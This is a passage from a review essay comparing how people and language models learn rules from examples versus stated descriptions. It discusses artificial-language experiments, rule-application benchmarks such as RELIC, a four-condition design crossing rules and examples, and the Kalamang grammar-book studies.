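Participants controlled the computer better in their second block of 30 turns than in their first, but they did no better on questions about how it worked. Another group got a detailed explanation of the formula between two blocks. They answered the questions better than people who didn't get one, but were no better at making the computer friendly.

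Shanks and St. John suggest that people learn from practice what to do in particular situations, while the questions are about the system's general structure. People might be aware of both kinds of knowledge and still be unable to use one in place of the other. So although the findings look like evidence for two separate learning systems, one of them unconscious, they may have another explanation.

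Hayes and Broadbent (1988) looked for stronger evidence by comparing two versions of a similar task, with attitudes numbered from 1 to 12:

Immediate version: Oₜ = Iₜ − 2 + r
Delayed version: Oₜ = Iₜ₋₁ − 2 + r

Here Oₜ is the computer's attitude on turn t, Iₜ is the participant's, and r is −1, 0 or 1 at random. In the immediate version, a participant who chooses 9 gets 6, 7 or 8 back. In the delayed version, that choice affects the computer's attitude on the next turn. People could describe the immediate rule accurately but not the delayed one. Partway through, the experimenters changed −2 to +2. When people did nothing else, this change disrupted the delayed version more, but when they also had to produce random letters or digits, it disrupted the immediate version more. A distraction with opposite effects on the two tasks would be hard to explain with a single learning system. But Green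 and Shanks (1993) repeated the experiment and found that the change affected both versions about equally.

In other tasks, people can use instructions immediately. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, reviews research on rapid instructed task learning, the ability to do a new task correctly on the first attempt after being told how. People who are told which response to make to each of several unfamiliar stimuli can respond accurately on the first trial, while macaques need many trials to learn such simple associations. Shanks and St. John give an example from outside the laboratory, telling male from female day-old chicks. Professionals trained on examples need about 2.4 months of practice to reach 95% accuracy, but novices who learned one simple rule reached 90% immediately.

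The results may differ from Berry and Broadbent's because the instructions specify different things. A rule for sorting chicks specifies what to look for and how to respond, whereas the formula describes how the computer behaves, so people still have to work out their best choice on every turn. Someone may therefore understand a stated rule but not benefit from it, because they may still have to work out most of what to do.

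Kumar also proposes that evolution gave people a bias towards following instructions, similar to the one that instruction tuning gives language models. Kumar suggests tests for this hypothesis, but the evidence that people can succeed at a task the first time they are instructed does not depend on it.

### Artificial languages given to models

People given only examples do not always learn implicitly in the psychologists' sense. Moreton and Pertsova (2024), in *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning*, ran five online experiments on patterns in made-up words, with 671 participants. In every condition, some people learned implicitly and others worked explicitly. Previous research suggests that people who look for a rule tend to improve suddenly when they find it, and that their accuracy depends on whether they can state it, while implicit learners tend to improve gradually.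 Averaging across participants can hide both patterns.

The same caution applies to Ma and Xu's study, which adapted three artificial-language experiments for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. Both models are well behind today's leading ones, and o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it could have worked out a rule in words before answering.

The first experiment used made-up nouns such as *mawg* and *tomber*. In one condition, five of nine nouns took the plural ending *-ka* and the other four each had a different ending. In the other condition, only three took *-ka*. The models read short English paragraphs containing the nouns and then gave plurals for six new nouns. The table shows how often each group used *-ka*. The human figures come from the original study.

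| Group | Five regular nouns | Three regular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

The nouns with *-ka* appeared most often, so *-ka* made up 75.5% of the plurals in the first condition and 59.2% in the second. Adults and o3-mini roughly matched these proportions. Like the children, GPT-4o used *-ka* far less when most of the nouns were irregular, but its rate was much lower than theirs in both conditions. When Ma and Xu asked the models how they had chosen, o3-mini correctly identified *-ka* as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o never did.

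The second experiment used two-phrase sentences in which each marker word could appear only with certain other words. After being given 24 correct sentences, participants judged 96 more without feedback. With frequent markers, people's errors fell from 6.5 to 2.1 per 24 sentences over the four rounds of the test. Neither model improved. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences, while o3-mini rejected almost every sentence. In some runs, o3-mini's stated reason was that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples. The prompt may have contributed to this because it left out that new sentences could also be correct.

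The models came closest to people in the third experiment, which used letter strings from two finite-state grammars and gave feedback after every judgment. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler grammar, as people had. But the objection to Reber's experiment applies here too. Each incorrect string differed from a correct one by a single letter, as XXTJ does from XXVJ, so knowing the letter pairs could have been enough to detect many of the incorrect strings. The follow-up questions were also about fragments, such as which letters were likely to come after X. Ma and Xu call the answers implicit knowledge, but Shanks and St. John would probably count correct answers to such direct questions as evidence of explicit knowledge.

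Ma and Xu conclude that how closely models resemble people depends on the area of language. Their results vary by area, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the third task gave feedback on each answer.

### What does not carry over from people to models

Human participants had to remember the strings they had studied, so they may have kept only fragments. Ma and Xu's prompts still contained the examples when the model answered, so a model that fails to use them has not forgotten them as a person might, and one that succeeds may be comparing the new case directly with the examples. Repeated runs are also a poor substitute for separate participants. Fifteen runs of GPT-4o use the same weights, so they are more like testing one person fifteen times, with no memory of the earlier sessions, than testing fifteen people.

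Awareness is a more serious problem. Psychologists can dispute whether a recognition test detects everything a person is conscious of, but they do not doubt that the person is conscious. Whether a model is conscious is an open question, so answering correctly without being able to state the rule does not show that a model learned unconsciously.

Language models also have no stage without language, because even before instruction tuning they have been trained on grammar books and worked exercises. The adults in these experiments had used language all their lives too, but researchers can also study learning from examples in subjects who have little or no language and cannot follow a verbal explanation. They have tested one-year-olds on artificial grammars and trained macaques with rewards.

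## Applying a stated rule with no examples

Ellis could not find out what people do with a rule alone, but an experimenter can find out what a language model does by stating the rule in the prompt and leaving out examples. If the model's answers are correct and change when the rule changes, the model has used the stated rule explicitly.

### A new rule and a false one

The rule has to be new to the model. Otherwise a correct answer may come from pretraining, as it can with the Celsius formula. To avoid this, experimenters generate rules at random or invent rules that go against ordinary usage.

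These experiments also need a control, because any extra text in a prompt can change a model's answers. A long explanation of one grammatical construction might improve judgments about all constructions by making grammatical terms more likely in the model's reasoning. An experimenter can check for this by replacing the rule with an irrelevant one of similar length. A stricter control is a misleading rule that requires a different answer. If the model uses the rule, it should give an answer that would have been wrong under the original rule.

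In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022), Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick showed why such controls matter. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using small numbers of examples paired with various instructions. The models often learned as fast with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with good ones. Because the models had examples to learn from, this does not show that they would have ignored an instruction given alone. But a researcher who had tested only the good instructions could easily have credited those instructions with what the models learned from the examples.

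In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) showed models two sentences, one grammatical and one not, and asked which was more acceptable, so guessing would give 50%. Some prompts also included an explanation of about 250 words of the grammatical rule that distinguished the two sentences. As a control, others explained the "null quotative", which was irrelevant to all the pairs. The table shows the average scores on English sentences, without chain of thought.

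| Explanation in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 78.0% |
| Irrelevant | 64.1% | 75.8% |
| Relevant | 72.5% | 90.2% |
| All the explanations together | 61.3% | 77.8% |

The irrelevant explanation did not help, so the improvement depended on the grammatical information in the relevant one. The relevant explanation stopped helping when it was one of many, perhaps because the models then had to find it.

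In Chinese, a question that offers alternatives with the word *haishi* cannot also contain the question particle *ma*. Without an explanation of this rule, GPT-3.5 chose the correct sentence over the incorrect one only 18.7% of the time, and asking it to reason step by step did not help (16.7%). With an explanation, it scored 100%. Explanations helped much less with the small words that Chinese puts between a number and a noun. The right word depends on the particular noun, and a general rule does not give the word for each noun.

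Scheinberg and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 write the explanations. They gave the models sample pairs for reference but told them to leave out full example sentences, and a small manual check suggested that the explanations contained none. The explanations could still mention particular words. For example, one recommends "who" or "what" when part of a sentence is missing information.

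A bigger limitation is that none of the rules was new. English and Chinese grammar are in the models' training data, so an explanation may have triggered something a model had already learned. The experiment also did not include a reversed rule, which would lead a model that followed it to choose the ungrammatical sentence. The experiment is good evidence that models use the content of an explanation, but it does not show that they can apply a rule that was absent from their training data.

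Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used invented languages to test whether models can apply a stated rule without examples. They described each language in words and chose features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so that relying on familiar patterns of wording would often lead to a wrong answer. They tested four models, one both with and without reasoning, and collected 50 outputs for each rule in each of the five settings. For each rule, at least one model showed clear evidence of following it, and most models did so for most rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

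The title refers to the view that language models only recombine familiar word patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues argue against a strong version of that view, so a few clear successes are enough for their purpose. They do not claim that models apply new rules reliably, and performance varied widely between models.

### Functions, colours and Kalamang

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared rules and examples using two OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama 2 models, all now several generations old. However, they never tested a rule without examples.

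In one experiment, GPT-4-turbo answered five questions about each of 40 made-up linear functions, with slopes and constants between −20 and 20. It answered 30% correctly when given five examples of the function and 96% when also given the function itself. The 66-point difference is the gain from adding the rule to the examples, though the general instruction changed too, from using the input-output pairs to applying the function. GPT-4-turbo could probably have applied a formula without any examples, but the experiment did not test this.

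The second task used a small language of six words. Four stand for colours: "lug" means blue, "dax" green, "wif" red and "zup" yellow. The rule for "bluf" is "repeat the last action twice", and the rule for "walm" is the same with "three times" in place of "twice".

The correct output for "lug walm dax bluf" is "blue blue blue green green". The true rules improved the scores of every model except the smaller Llama. The prompt again contained examples, which may have mattered more than in the first task because the last two rules are ambiguous. Someone who says "blue" and then repeats it twice has said it three times, yet the correct output for "lug bluf" is "blue blue". The prompt included this pair as an example. A model given only the rules could have interpreted them in an ordinary way and still answered incorrectly.

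Liu and colleagues also asked the models to work out the rules from examples and then use them. GPT-4-turbo found the meaning of "lug" in 70% to 88% of cases, depending on how the experimenters chose among its guesses, but the meaning of "bluf" in only 10% to 23%. Even so, it translated better with its own rules than with the true ones, perhaps partly because the true rules were ambiguous.

The third task was translation between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. Adding a word list and a sketch of the grammar to sample sentences helped most models little. When the GPT models had to work out 18 features of the grammar themselves, they got at most five right. Translation requires applying many rules at once, and a sketch leaves much out, so this result is weaker evidence than the first two about how well models apply a single clear rule.

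The study also measured the correlation between whether GPT-3.5-turbo named the right function and whether it answered correctly from examples alone. The correlation was 0.0013, close to zero, so the model was no more likely to answer correctly when it could name the function. Liu and colleagues could not calculate this correlation for GPT-4-turbo because the functions it settled on were consistently correct.

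This is evidence that a weak model can have one of the two abilities without the other. However, when the model failed to name a function exactly, its attempt could still be partly right, since the slopes it proposed had a correlation of 0.56 with the true ones. The model also named functions and gave answers in separate prompts, so it may not have used a function it named in one prompt when answering in the other.

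### When the cases get longer

A rule for strings or numbers usually applies to inputs of any length. Applying the same rule to a longer input takes more steps, so testing a model on increasingly long inputs can show how long an input can get before the model makes mistakes.

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models randomly generated grammars and asked whether each grammar could produce a particular string. Their simplest example has seven rules. The starting symbol, S, becomes A followed by B. A becomes C followed by D, and B becomes E followed by F. The last four rules turn C into t43, D into t51, E into t66 and F into t72.

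Starting from S, the rules produce only t43 t51 t66 t72, so the answer for t51 t43 t66 t72 is no. In larger grammars, the same symbol can have many possible replacements, and a model has to search for a combination that produces the given string. Petty and colleagues included no example strings with answers in the prompts because a model might use them to find shortcuts, such as which symbols tend to appear together in correct strings.

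The test used 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The experimenters tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The scores give yes and no cases equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. o3 averaged 70.4%, GPT-4.1-mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. The other five models, including the full GPT-4.1, scored between 48% and 54%.

Performance on easy cases was much better than these averages. Some models were highly accurate with small grammars, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote out a complete and correct derivation of a five-symbol string. Accuracy fell steeply at a string length between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. With the largest grammars, every model was at or below chance. Some models almost stopped distinguishing between strings. GPT-4.1-mini answered yes to nearly all 50-symbol strings, while GPT-4.1 answered no to most strings of any length.

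Standard methods for this problem take time proportional to the number of rules multiplied by the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols needs about a thousand times as much work as one of five. The models' reasoning did not lengthen nearly that much. It was longest on fairly short strings, at about a tenth of the length the experimenters allowed, and became shorter as the strings got longer.

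Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. As strings grew longer, the models wrote fewer derivations and guessed more often from features such as a string's length. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but its length rose and fell as it did for the GPT-4.1 models, so o3 and o4-mini probably also moved from derivations toward guesses.

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, also varied the type of rule. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise their strings. The simplest languages need only a fixed amount. Those at the next level need a stack, which lets the machine reach only the item it stored last. The third level needs memory proportional to the input's length, and the fourth needs unlimited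 memory.

The benchmark has 115 tasks, most of them newly written. In a typical task, the model reads a description of a machine and must report several facts about its run on a given string, such as its final state and the number of steps. An answer counts as accurate only if every part is right. The table shows the accuracy of four of the twelve models and splits the stack level by whether the machine has only one possible move at each step or can have several.

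| Model | Fixed memory | Stack, one move | Stack, several moves | Memory in proportion to input | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |

The table doesn't support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls strictly from one level to the next. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B comes close to that pattern, but GPT-5 did worst on the second-easiest level and about as well on the hardest as on the second-hardest. Each level also has so few tasks that a single one can move a score by several points. The effect of length is clearer, since accuracy fell sharply for all the models as the input strings grew.

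The low scores may be partly due to the questions themselves. The example Dong and colleagues print is a machine for recognising palindromes, and its instructions give two different moves for the same state and symbol. Only the comments beside the moves suggest when to use each. A model could follow the listed moves and still get a different number of steps from the answer key.

Barman and colleagues found that stating a procedure did not prevent the decline with length in their test with lists of numbers, described earlier. The stated procedure helped only on short and medium lists. The model had to assume that every number was positive, read from left to right, and change its answer at the first counterexample. It had to remember only its current answer and its position in the list, so the rule's complexity is unlikely to explain the decline.

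The paper reports fuller results for addition. The prompt gave a procedure for adding two numbers column by column, carrying where needed, and told the model to write down the state of the calculation after every step. The paper shows a worked example beside the procedure, but it is unclear whether the prompt included it. Qwen3-32B, a smaller Alibaba model, got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82% to zero over the same increase in length.

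A correct sum was poor evidence that Qwen3-32B had used the procedure. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct set of steps. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero in the result at every step and ended in a state that would have given 100,000. It then answered 96,460, which is correct. It must have reached that answer in some other way, which is possible because addition is a familiar rule.

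Even so, the procedure seemed to help Qwen3-32B. At 35 digits, the model scored 39% with the procedure, 26% when it gave only the sum, and 14% when it reasoned in its own way. Since its steps were mostly wrong, the benefit may have come from copying out the numbers repeatedly, or from something else about the prompt. Testing a misleading procedure of the same length would have helped to settle this. The other models nearly always scored lower with the procedure than with the better of the two alternatives.

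Results in geometry were similar. Barman and colleagues stated a test for each problem, for example that points lie on a sphere of radius one if each satisfies x² + y² + z² = 1. They asked for a calculation followed by yes or no. OLMo-2-32B, an open model, answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its responses had both the right answer and a sound calculation. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 62.0% and 61.6%, so its correct answers almost always came from the stated rule.

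### Not understood, or understood and badly carried out

A model that fails on long cases may have misunderstood the rule, or it may have understood the rule and made mistakes in applying it, as people do in long division. Dong and colleagues favour the second explanation. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 grade incorrect responses on a scale of one to five, and most models scored above four for interpreting the terminology but below four for applying the machine's rules.

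This is weak support. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved only 12.5% of the tasks itself, so its assessments of where other models went wrong may be unreliable. Using terms such as "state" and "transition" correctly also shows little about whether a model has understood a particular machine, just as reciting the maxims shows little about how well Ryle's chess player can play.

Repeated attempts are somewhat better evidence. When Dong and colleagues took 32 answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 for each task, at least one was fully correct on 39.1% of tasks. A model that had misread the rules should make the same mistake each time, although with so many attempts some correct answers may have been lucky.

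Petty and colleagues trained two small Gemma models from Google on grammars and strings with the correct answers, reasoning that this should help if the models had misunderstood the task. Neither improved significantly. This makes it less likely that the models had only misunderstood the task, but they could have lacked both the understanding and the skill, since training on yes-or-no answers would not teach a model how to search for a derivation. The correct derivations for short strings are stronger evidence of understanding, because they show that GPT-4.1-mini could interpret and combine the rules.

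The clearest evidence comes from another experiment by Barman and colleagues, which varied how much working the model wrote while keeping the rule the same. Each rule combined up to five operations, such as doubling and subtracting, on numbers from 1 to 9. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 27.5% of the time when it had to give only the final number, and 97.2% of the time when it wrote the result of each operation. It also got 99.6% of the individual operations right when asked about them separately. When letters replaced the numbers, it wrote the correct final expression 83.8% of the time, even without intermediate steps. The model probably could not have achieved these results if it had misunderstood the rules, so its errors when giving only the final number were mostly errors in carrying them out.

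This method can separate the two explanations more generally. An experimenter can test each operation alone, then ask the model to apply the whole rule with and without writing out the steps. If accuracy recovers when the model writes the steps, it had understood the rule. If it makes the same mistake either way, even on short cases, it has probably misread the rule. For example, a model that took "bluf" to mean two extra repetitions would turn "lug bluf" into three blues every time. Small changes to the rule also help, because a model that has understood the rule should change its answers to match whenever the case is short enough for it to finish.

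A gradual decline in accuracy on longer problems can't establish which method a model is using. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would complete 35 steps 70% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time, so a model could understand a rule perfectly and still fail on most long cases. Qwen3-32B gets 90% of five-digit sums right, so by the same calculation it would be expected to get about 48% (0.9⁷) on sums seven times as long. Its actual accuracy is close to that, at 39%, but its written steps show that it was mostly not using the stated procedure.

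The GPT-4.1 models in *RELIC* often abandoned derivations on long strings and guessed, with most of their output allowance unused. Neither of the two explanations covers these failures, because the models had not misread the rules, at least on short strings, and had not made a mistake partway through applying them. An experimenter could require a full derivation to test whether they would have succeeded by continuing.

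The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the lengths at which the older models failed are a poor guide to where current models begin to fail.

Many current models can also write and run programs, which largely removes the problem of long cases. Conventional programs solved each of the tasks set by Dong and colleagues in under a thousandth of a second. If a model turns a stated rule into a program that works at every length, it has understood the rule well enough to translate it, and its earlier mistakes were in carrying the rule out. Such a program is better evidence of understanding on some tasks than on others. For *RELIC*, a model could write a standard parser, which textbooks describe in full, and copy the grammar into it without working through the rules. For one of the invented languages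 described in words, it would first have to work out what the description requires.

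## What examples add once the rule has been stated

Testing a rule alone shows what a model can do with it. But many real prompts contain a rule and examples together, and either could be responsible for a correct answer. To find out how much each contributes, an experimenter can put the same questions to a model in four conditions, with a prompt that contains neither the rule nor examples, only the rule (R), only examples (E), or both (RE). Three quantities follow from the four scores:

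Gain from examples = RE − R
Gain from the rule = RE − E
Interaction = RE − R − E + neither

The interaction is the gain from examples once the rule has been stated minus the gain from examples without the rule (E − neither). If it is negative, the examples help less when the model already has the rule, as expected if both supply the same information. If it is positive, the rule and the examples make each other more useful, perhaps because the rule identifies which feature of the examples matters.

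The table shows two invented cases, with scores in per cent.

| Invented case | Neither | R | E | RE | Gain from examples | Gain from the rule | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 5 | 15 | −35 |
| Model B | 10 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 0 | −5 |

Model A can do most of the task with either kind of help. Examples raise its score by 40 points when it has no rule, but by only 5 when it has one. Model B relies on the examples. The rule raises its score by 5 points when it has no examples, but doesn't raise it further once it has them. An experimenter who tested the models with examples alone would score both at 50 and miss this difference.

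Few studies run all four conditions. Liu and colleagues and Ellis, for example, never tested a rule alone.

### When examples add nothing

If adding examples to a stated rule does not improve a model's performance, the model may understand the rule explicitly and not need to see it applied. The lack of improvement can also have other causes.

If a model scores 100% with the rule alone, adding examples cannot raise its score, however it reached that score. This ceiling also distorts the interaction between the rule and the examples, which is RE − R − E + N, where R is the score with the rule alone, E with examples alone, RE with both, and N with neither. If R and E are both 90 and N is 10, the interaction cannot be higher than −70, because RE cannot exceed 100.

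Pretraining can also explain a zero gain from examples. If a model scores 95% in all four conditions on converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the examples add nothing because the model already knew the formula. The gain is also zero when a model can use neither the rule nor the examples, but then its score is low in every condition. A high score in the "neither" condition identifies the first case, and a low score with the rule identifies the second. A large rise from "neither" to R, together with answers that change when the rule changes, is better evidence of explicit use than a zero gain.

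A positive gain doesn't prove poor understanding either. Examples can settle an ambiguity in the rule, as the pair "lug bluf" and "blue blue" did in Liu and colleagues' colour language. They can show that the answer should be written as "287" rather than "f(15) = 287". They may also help a model use information that is already in its prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on predicting moves around a graph. The models needed examples that contained both walks around the graph and questions and answers about it, and neither was enough alone.

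### What examples show besides the rule

Examples can help even when their outputs are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models, including GPT-3, prompts that usually contained 16 examples of a classification or multiple-choice task. They then replaced each correct label with a random one, so that a review praising a film might carry the label "negative". This lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and most models still did better than with no examples.

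Min and colleagues found that other features of the examples mattered more. When they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, the scores of several models fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points if models had to produce the label themselves. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing models what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

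Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished recognising a task from learning it. A model that sees film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" can recognise a familiar task and do it as it learned to in pretraining, even if the labels are shuffled. To test learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and changed which number went with which kind of review for every prompt, so that a model could learn the pairing only from the examples. The result depended on the size of the models and the number of examples.

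As models grew and were given more examples, their scores stayed roughly flat with shuffled labels but rose with arbitrary numbers as labels. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with numbers as with ordinary labels. The gap between scores with correct and shuffled labels also widened. Min and colleagues had found this gap to be small, but most of their experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters.

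Even with arbitrary numbers as labels, a model may not need to learn much. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, it might recognise that the reviews differ in sentiment and learn only that 1 stands for "positive". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the distinction with evidence from inside models. Removing one set of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, made recognition collapse, while removing another set mainly reduced accuracy.

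In the four-condition design, a gain from examples can therefore come from information about the task's inputs and permitted answers. An experimenter can check this by adding a condition whose prompt contains the rule, sample inputs and a list of permitted answers, but does not show which answer belongs to which input. If the model does as well as it does with real examples, the gain did not depend on the pairings.

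### How much an ideal learner would gain

If a description leaves something unspecified, examples should help even a learner that uses the description perfectly. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) worked out how much examples should help in some simple statistical tasks.

In their tests of language models, the task was to estimate an unknown mean from numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60. The prompt could also include a description, such as that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. This is less than a stated rule in the full sense, because it narrows down the answer without fixing it. With a description centred on m and n examples whose average is ȳ, the best estimate is

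(cm + nȳ) / (c + n).

Here c, the number of examples that would be as precise as the description, equals 60² divided by the square of the description's standard deviation. Suppose m is 510 and four examples average 550. If the description's standard deviation is 10, c is 36 and the best estimate is 514, so the examples barely change the estimate. If the standard deviation is 60, c is 1 and the best estimate is 542.

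Nguyen and colleagues measured the value of a description as the number of additional examples a model would need to be equally accurate without it. For an ideal predictor, the most precise description was worth about 35 examples. Without reasoning, each of the five models tested got less than a third of that value from it. With reasoning, four of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came close to the ideal predictor's accuracy.

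These models could have done well by trusting every description, since the precise descriptions were also more accurate. So Nguyen and colleagues gave the same descriptions but stated their standard deviation as 30 instead of the correct 10. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B then relied on the descriptions less, by about as much as the ideal predictor did. The models were using the descriptions explicitly, because their behaviour changed with the stated standard deviation.

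Examples also help show whether a description applies to the task. In a version of the problem with five unknown quantities, Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a very precise description is worth about 106 examples if it is certain to be about the right task, but fewer than five if there is a 10% chance that it is about a different one. After 100 examples, which provide evidence about whether it applies, the doubtful description is worth about 84 more. A model may therefore gain from examples because it reasonably allows for the chance that the rule does not apply.

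### A grammar book taken apart

Researchers had found that a model could translate to and from Kalamang with a grammar book in its prompt, so it appeared to learn the language from a description. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's explanations from its parallel sentences (Kalamang sentences and phrases with English translations). They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can fit the whole book in its prompt, on 100 sentences in each direction.

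The translations were scored with chrF++, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short runs of letters, single words and pairs of words. A perfect match scores 100. A translation with the right words but a wrong ending on one of them still gets most of the credit, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30% of the sentences were correct.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
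|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Parallel sentences only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The sentences clearly contributed more than the explanations in both directions. In translation into Kalamang, the sentences added 11.8 points and the explanations added 3.6, with an interaction of −8.0. In translation into English, the sentences added 6.9 points and the explanations reduced the score by 0.3, with an interaction of −15.1.

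Aycock and colleagues report that the explanations add only 0.7 points to the score for translation into Kalamang. That figure matches a comparison with a tidied set of the sentences, which scored 33.7 and included a gloss for each word. But the glosses mark features such as person and number, so they also supply some grammar. For translation into English, the same comparison would give the explanations a gain of 1.6 points instead of a loss of 0.3. The paper also reports that removing the parallel sentences lowers the score by up to 8 points. This is the difference between using the sentences alone and the explanations alone. Removing the sentences from the whole book lowers the score by 11.8 points.

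The explanations alone doubled the score that Gemini got with no material, but Aycock and colleagues suggest that the gain came from the vocabulary in the explanations rather than the grammar. Across their prompts, scores rose roughly linearly with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and explanations mention many words. A plain word list scored 29.1 into Kalamang and 27.9 into English, higher than the explanations in both directions. The grammar may still have contributed something, but these scores give little reason to think it contributed much.

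The pattern was similar in Nepali and Guarani, where the example sentences alone mostly did as well as the whole book or better. Gemini scored 42.5 when translating into Nepali with no material and 42.6 with the whole book. It already knew some Nepali, so there was less for either part of the book to add.

Grammatical information did help slightly with two other tasks when it was presented in a different form. Aycock and colleagues wrote a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features, such as its word order, and added it to the parallel sentences. When Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it scored up to 3 points higher with this combination than with the sentences alone, and up to 8 points higher than with the whole book. When it had to label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role, it got 46.1% right with the summary and sentences, 45.4% with the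 sentences alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the book's explanations alone. The summary was not much shorter than those explanations, at about 68,000 tokens against 81,000, so if it was easier to use, its length is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Rules for languages no model had seen

Gemini had to find the relevant passages in a long book before it could apply them. Marmonier and colleagues removed that difficulty by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, only the grammar excerpt and dictionary entries it needed for each translation. They tested it on 14 kinds of phrase or sentence, with 100 items of each kind.

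Every item had its own cipher, which replaced some letters with others and some with pairs of letters. The endings of French and Latin words therefore stayed regular but looked unfamiliar. In half of the French items, the researchers also reversed the letters, which turned endings into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match. Most of the test words never appeared in the excerpts, so the model could not copy their forms.

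One prompt contained only the dictionary entries, a second added the translated examples from the grammar excerpt, and a third added the whole excerpt, which contains both the examples and the explanations. The difference in results between the second and third prompts is the gain from stating the rule. No prompt contained the explanations without the examples, so the gain from adding examples to a stated rule is unknown.

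With only the dictionary, GPT-4o-mini translated nothing correctly into the new languages, so it had not worked out the ciphers. The table shows the percentage of correct translations into these languages with chain of thought, before and after further training.

| What the model had to produce | Examples, before | Whole excerpt, before | Examples, after | Whole excerpt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
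| Plural nouns | 15 | 66 | 7 | 98 |
| Plural masculine nouns with adjectives | 2.5 | 31 | 5 | 95 |
| Plural feminine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 3 | 5 | 91 |
| Verb forms | 6 | 20 | 3 | 76 |
| Feminine nouns and adjectives with an agreeing participle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Latin verb with subject and object | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 kinds | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 62.9 |

Before training, the explanations raised the score for plural nouns by 51 points, but they soon stopped helping as the grammar became more complicated. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine, so the model had to form the feminine before it could form the plural. That extra step reduced accuracy from 31% to 3%. Translating into English was easier, and the explanations raised the average for that task from 22.8% to 32.4%.

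Marmonier and colleagues then trained the model on about 5,000 French-based exercises, each in a new cipher and most with written-out reasoning. The average gain from the rule rose from 7.7 to 61.5 points, while the examples alone remained almost useless. The model had to take the new endings from each excerpt, so it was making far more use of the explanations. But it did no better on the Latin-based languages, which the training had left out, and its average score when translating them into English fell from 10.25% to 1.33%. It may have learned how French grammar works and used the excerpts mainly to find the new endings.

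The two studies measured different things, so their apparent disagreement may not be real. Marmonier and colleagues gave no credit for a word with a wrong ending, with a partial exception for misplaced adjectives, whereas chrF++ deducts only a little for such an error. Their scoring was therefore much more sensitive to grammar, and their prompts contained little irrelevant material. A control with an irrelevant explanation of the same length would have strengthened their result.

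### Later tests on Kalamang and invented languages

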